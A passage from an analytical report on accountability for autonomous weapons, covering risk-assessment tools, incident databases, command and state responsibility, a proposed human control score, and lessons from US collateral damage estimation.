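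Explaining a decision is also different from answering for it. An engineer might explain that the munition struck the lorry because its load of pipes looked like launch tubes. Somebody answers for the strike only if a person or institution with authority judges whether the launch was justified and can impose consequences, such as punishment or compensation. An army can explain a mistake fully without anyone answering for it, and a government can compensate the family without learning why the munition went wrong.

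People disagree about how explainable an autonomous weapon must be. Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, writes in *Command Responsibility* that investigators must be able to find out why the software acted as it did. If they cannot, he expects commanders to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Deveraux doubts that machine learning can always meet this requirement and thinks policy may have to rely more on audits after the event.

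If investigators had the munition's image of the lorry, they could run it through the same software again with the pipes removed or the background changed, and see what altered the answer. They may not need a full account of how the software works. In the test mission they probably wouldn't have the image, because jamming stops the munition from sending anything before it strikes and destroys itself.

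The table shows what the tools would leave behind.

| Tool | Record | Who can read it | What follows from a bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senior review | Evidence submitted to three officials, and their decision | Department officials; the Pentagon has declined to discuss particular weapons | The officials can refuse approval, but the deputy secretary can waive the review |
| Browne and Bailey's gates | Findings at each of the five gates | Not specified | Deployment may stop, but urgent need can justify an exception |
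| Panwar's and Shanahan's tiers | A rating for a type of weapon | Anyone, for the ten ratings Panwar published | Stricter safeguards or, at the top level, a possible ban |
| JSP 936 | A rating of the residual ethical risk | Ministry officials | Someone more senior must approve, or the ministry must halt the work |
| Blanchard and colleagues' matrix | A rating for a weapon in a particular setting, and the strength of the evidence | Not specified | It depends on limits that nobody has set yet |
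| CNA's questions | Answers and contract requirements | Buyers, suppliers and the commander's staff | The supplier fixes the problem, or someone accepts the risk or stops |
| Australian tools | A checklist, a risk matrix and an assurance plan | Developers and the defence department | A named person has to deal with the problem |
| Deveraux's checklist | Limits and a justification in the unit's orders | The chain of command and investigators | Not specified |

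Most people who read the assessments work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and no tool gives the family of a lorry driver hit by mistake a right to see anything. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned which lorries confuse the munition could disguise launchers as other vehicles. But an army could publish where its munitions struck and how many strikes were mistaken without revealing how the recognition software works.

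### Proposals for better records

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) propose keeping records on individual capabilities, such as navigation or target recognition. They argue that engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, so autonomous weapons are not a distinct class to regulate. Rules written for such a class may also miss other dangerous systems, such as software that only recommends targets but leads to many more civilian deaths.

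One proposal is to create two kinds of database. A public, international one would describe each capability, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Each weapon's developers would keep a second, mostly confidential database with 11 categories. Four would cover the same information as the public database, but for that particular weapon. The rest would cover its internal components, the outside networks and inputs it depends on, and the risks at five stages from design to use in the field.

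The worked example is facial recognition. The public entry would include a warning that a weapon could use the technology to hunt one person, or everyone with a certain characteristic, such as wearing glasses. It would also record that unverified errors can lead to attacks on the wrong people. The weapon's own database would address whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, whether a disguise defeats it, and what a recognition rate of 96 per cent means. It would also cover combinations of technologies. For example, facial recognition on a drone with good navigation might help an army find a terrorist or help a dictator terrorise citizens.

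A similar entry for vehicle recognition might record that another programme's software confused launchers with lorries carrying pipes. The brigade's suppliers could then test for the same fault. After a mistaken strike, investigators could see whether anyone had recorded the danger and, if so, at which stage.

However, much of the example consists of questions, and Conn and colleagues do not say what evidence would answer them. A developer could write "may confuse similar vehicles" and leave out the error rate. Developers and governments are encouraged, but not required, to contribute to the public database, and they have reasons to withhold the worst faults of weapons in service. The public would learn that vehicle recognition can fail, but not which munitions fail or around which vehicles.

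Deveraux's mishap database would record what happens when units use autonomous weapons. He suggests that units file a report for each use, review the weapon's effect on the operation, and share the lessons with everyone involved in developing the weapon and training its users. Reports on uneventful missions matter as much as reports on accidents, because ten mistaken strikes in 20 missions indicate a much higher error rate than ten in 2,000.

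Both proposals borrow from aviation, where investigators look for causes throughout an aircraft's life, from design to flight. The comparison is weaker for a munition behind enemy lines, because an air force notices when one of its aircraft crashes, but the brigade may never learn that its munition hit a lorry. The database could therefore have the fewest records where the weapon does the most harm. The US military also keeps aviation safety investigations separate from legal ones so that witnesses can speak freely. Deveraux wants incident reports to support both learning and accountability. Operators who expect punishment may report less, so an army would probably also need two separate inquiries.

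AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) covers the whole life of a military AI system. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled this toolkit from the advice of 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields. Several of its practices concern records:

- Developers document gaps and biases in the training data, and make sure that other people read and understand the document.
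- Testers keep a record that lets others trace their decisions, and independent auditors check the system without relying on the supplier's claims.
- Units log the targeting process, in more detail for riskier systems.
- A "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, collects data on malfunctions and accidents. People involved in the event add their own accounts.
- After use, a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts compares the results with the original risk assessment. The unit records whether to keep using the system, update it, pause it or withdraw it.

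The comparison after use is the most valuable of these for accountability, because it could show that an army's risk assessments are consistently too optimistic. The toolkit also warns testers against merely following a checklist, since staff may use legal and ethical frameworks just to get a project delivered. But its practices are voluntary, and it notes that no transparency standards yet exist for the design, data and models of these systems. The toolkit's agreement with Conn and colleagues is not independent support, because Conn belonged to the project team and Assaad was one of the 49 contributors.

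The toolkit suggests that a black box could send its data to remote storage instead of being a physical device. In the test mission, jamming would block the transmission. The brigade might recover more data by using munitions that fly home if they find no target, as some of Deveraux's would. Their recordings could show how close they came to attacking lorries, although those from munitions that attacked would still be lost.

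### The responsibility gap

According to West, critics of autonomous weapons expect responsibility gaps, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. One reason is that so many people help to build, program and deploy a weapon that investigators may not be able to identify who was at fault. The other is that even if they can, prosecutors may not be able to prove that this person had the intention or knowledge that a war crime requires.

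West, a Canadian legal scholar and former army officer, considers these worries overblown. She points out that a civilian's death is not always evidence of a crime, whatever the weapon. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle. Many people also contribute to ordinary weapons, yet courts can still hold individuals to account.

West accepts that a gap in accountability may remain in rare cases, which she divides into malfunctions and errors, following the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes. A malfunction is an unforeseeable hardware failure, such as a fin breaking in flight. An error is an unforeseeable software failure, such as when a munition cannot adapt to the battlefield and hits the wrong target. Neither is a crime if no person was at fault, but West acknowledges that errors are more likely with AI and relies on state responsibility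 to cover them.

The munitions' mistakes do not fit this category well, because the overall risk is foreseeable even though the individual mistakes are not. If tests show one mistake in 10,000 looks, nobody can predict which lorry a munition will strike, but the staff can calculate a 33 per cent chance that it will strike at least one. The commander therefore cannot call a mistaken strike a complete surprise. Investigators should ask whether taking that chance was reasonable and lawful, and they can answer only if somebody estimated it beforehand or should have done.

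### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies at every level of command and to civilian leaders of the military.

Miller uses this doctrine to define meaningful human control. He would require commanders to be able to understand the weapon's abilities and limits, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate effectively if it does something unexpected. The test mission meets the second requirement because the brigade sets the area and the three hours. It could meet the first with better test data. The third is the hardest because so little evidence would survive the strike.

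Commanders also have a duty to seek out information that is reasonably available, so they cannot escape blame by leaving the error rate blank in an assessment tool. If the form has no entry for errors involving lorries and the roads are full of lorries, a careful commander should notice the omission.

But the doctrine makes a commander responsible for other people's crimes, and a munition cannot commit a crime. If the operators followed lawful orders and the mistake came from the software, no subordinate has done anything that the commander should have prevented or punished. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was criminal, for example because the commander knew that the munitions could not distinguish lorries from launchers. Miller's argument is therefore more convincing about what commanders ought to do than about whether a court could convict them.

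Miller denies that unforeseeable actions by the weapon create a loophole. He argues that such an action is unforeseeable only the first time. After that, the commander has a duty to have it investigated and prevent it from happening again, and may be criminally liable for carrying on regardless. This argument depends on someone discovering the first mistake. If nobody observes the strike, a repeated mistake may be mistaken for a new one. An update can also introduce new faults, which would again be unforeseeable the first time they occur.

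### What a signature proves

A signed risk assessment can be very useful to investigators. A commander who signed an assessment giving a 33 per cent chance of a mistaken strike cannot later claim not to have known the risk. If the assessment gave 2 per cent because officials had assumed there would be only 20 lorries, investigators can ask who supplied the lorry count and whether the commander checked it against the traffic.

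The assessment form can also protect people who deserve scrutiny. Suppose a general presses the brigade by telephone to destroy the launchers before morning, and the supplier has described the munition as 99 per cent accurate, but only the commander signs the assessment. The general and the supplier can both say that the commander reviewed and accepted the risks, which in effect shifts the blame to the person who had the least time to examine the evidence.

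The law, as Miller describes it, offers some protection against this. A superior who gave the commander a wrong assessment of the weapon's reliability may face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly. The commander may still be liable if the weapon's limits should have been obvious. But investigators can apply these rules only if they know what the superior said, which a form with one signature does not record.

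Signing an assessment can also protect a commander more than it should. West asks whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised it in line with its intended use and the law, and fulfilled the duties of command if something went wrong. A completed assessment looks like good evidence on the first two points, even if the commander signed it without reading it.

An army could make the record fairer by requiring each contributor to sign for their own part. The engineer would sign for the error rate and the test conditions, the intelligence officer for the traffic estimate, and whoever requested the attack for its urgency. The record should include any objections, and a system outside the brigade should store it before launch so that nobody can rewrite it afterwards. The army should require the same record for a launch as for a refusal, so that paperwork does not become a reason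 to launch.

### A control score for holding states responsible

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, a preprint by Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), proposes treaty wording that would make the state answer for harm without anyone having to find a guilty individual. The paper is about software that selects and attacks computer systems without human approval of each attack. Its proposal starts from the existing rule that the conduct of a state's organs, such as its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine carried out the act.

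Under their proposal, a state that authorises such a weapon is responsible for the harm it does within its authorised limits. The state escapes only by showing both that the weapon's human control score was above a threshold at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. The score is a weighted average:

Score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Each letter stands for a rating from 0 to 1. U is how well the state understands the weapon, P is how well it can predict the targets, O is its ability to override the weapon, T is the time it has to intervene, and A is how well outsiders can audit the weapon's actions afterwards. The threshold depends on the target:

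Threshold = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking possible target is in fact civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set R at 15. The threshold is then 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when a target is certainly civilian.

Nayak and colleagues scored 11 cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states. All failed, with scores between 0.19 and 0.66. Only an invented defensive system passed, with 0.91, and only for targets that were not wholly civilian. When three copies of a language model rated the same cases independently, they gave the invented system between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed too under their ratings. Nayak and colleagues report this openly, call their weights illustrative, and acknowledge that no court has adopted a ratio of 15.

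The conclusion that the 11 operations had poor human control holds even if the ratings change a lot. The score is much less suitable for deciding whether a state is liable. A weapon that left no record of its actions would lose only the 0.10 for audit, so it could still score 0.90 and pass the lower threshold. Nayak and colleagues recognise that a good total can hide a bad component and recommend checking each one, but their treaty wording refers only to the total.

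The exemption is also hard to justify to a victim. If a weapon with a high score escaped its programmed limits and shut down a hospital, the state could avoid responsibility for the kind of failure that people fear most. A similar rule for physical weapons would at least not apply in the test mission, because the munitions would get zero for override with the radio link jammed and could score at most 0.70.

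Making the state responsible would still clearly help the lorry driver's family, because they could get compensation without proving what the commander was thinking. It would do less to change behaviour inside the army unless the cost of compensation falls on the people who approve and launch the weapons.

### The record of collateral damage estimation

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether any of these tools has made an armed force more accountable. The closest precedent is collateral damage estimation, the method that US planners use to predict how much a strike will harm civilians and civilian property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) combined it with the rules on places that forces must not attack. The method has five levels, and planners go on to the next only if the previous one leaves too much risk:

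1. Confirm that the target is valid and check for civilian buildings or people within the weapons' danger area.
2. Compare the size of the target and the distance to its neighbours with the effects of broad classes of weapon.
3. Look for a specific weapon that would destroy the target with less danger to its surroundings.
4. Refine the attack, for example by changing the fuse or the direction of approach.
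5. Estimate the number of civilian casualties from the types of building nearby and the time of day, and refer the strike to a more senior commander if the rules require it.

This resembles what the brigade needs, because planners produce an estimate before the attack and the result can change both the plan and who approves it. The method is also well established. A training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) sets standard course materials and exam questions so that planners across the armed forces apply it consistently.

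Consistent estimates can still be wrong. After visiting the sites of coalition air strikes in northern Iraq, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in the New York Times in 2017 that about one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample covered only a few areas, so the rate elsewhere may have been different, but a few missed cases could not explain such a large gap.

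Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times reported in 2021 that none of them included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and that the military had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments. The military had kept records, but they rarely led to anyone being held accountable for a death. The public learned what the records contained mainly because Khan sued for them.

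The drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 shows that a better estimate of the blast does not correct a mistaken belief about the target. American forces watched a car for hours, mistook its driver, who worked for an aid organisation, for a bomber, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

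Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon says its method is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Another Defense Daily article quotes an argument for checking the estimates against results. If the estimates were too high, correcting them would give commanders more freedom to attack, and if they were too low, recalibration could fix the error. Even a commander who cares mainly about the mission therefore has a reason to want honest follow-up.

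Some changes since then have weakened the checks. US doctrine used to require higher approval for any strike expected to cause more than a set number of civilian casualties, but the Pentagon dropped this cut-off in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such a cut-off forces people to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. It could also encourage planners to treat any number below it as permitted. The method has become less open too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), a later version of the instruction, was unclassified, but its successor is classified.

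In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and investigate it better, and created a centre to collect and apply the lessons. In 2025 news organisations reported that the department was moving to close the offices responsible for this work. A military can therefore keep producing risk estimates while losing the staff who compare them with what happened.

The comparison with autonomous weapons holds better for this institutional lesson than for the estimates themselves. Collateral damage estimation starts from an identified target at a known place and mostly predicts how the explosion will affect the surroundings. It excludes civilians whose presence planners cannot predict, such as people in passing cars. In the test mission, the main danger is that the munition selects a passing lorry as its target. A planner could correctly estimate that hitting a launcher in an empty field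 would harm no civilians, but that estimate would not account for the risk of the munition hitting a lorry instead.

Follow-up may also be harder than it was in Iraq and Syria, where the military usually knew where it had struck and often had video. The brigade will know only that its munitions were somewhere within 400 square km. But the munitions can make at most ten strikes, so a reconnaissance aircraft photographing the area the next day would have few wrecks to find. The army could then compare the number of burnt-out lorries with the number the commander had signed for.
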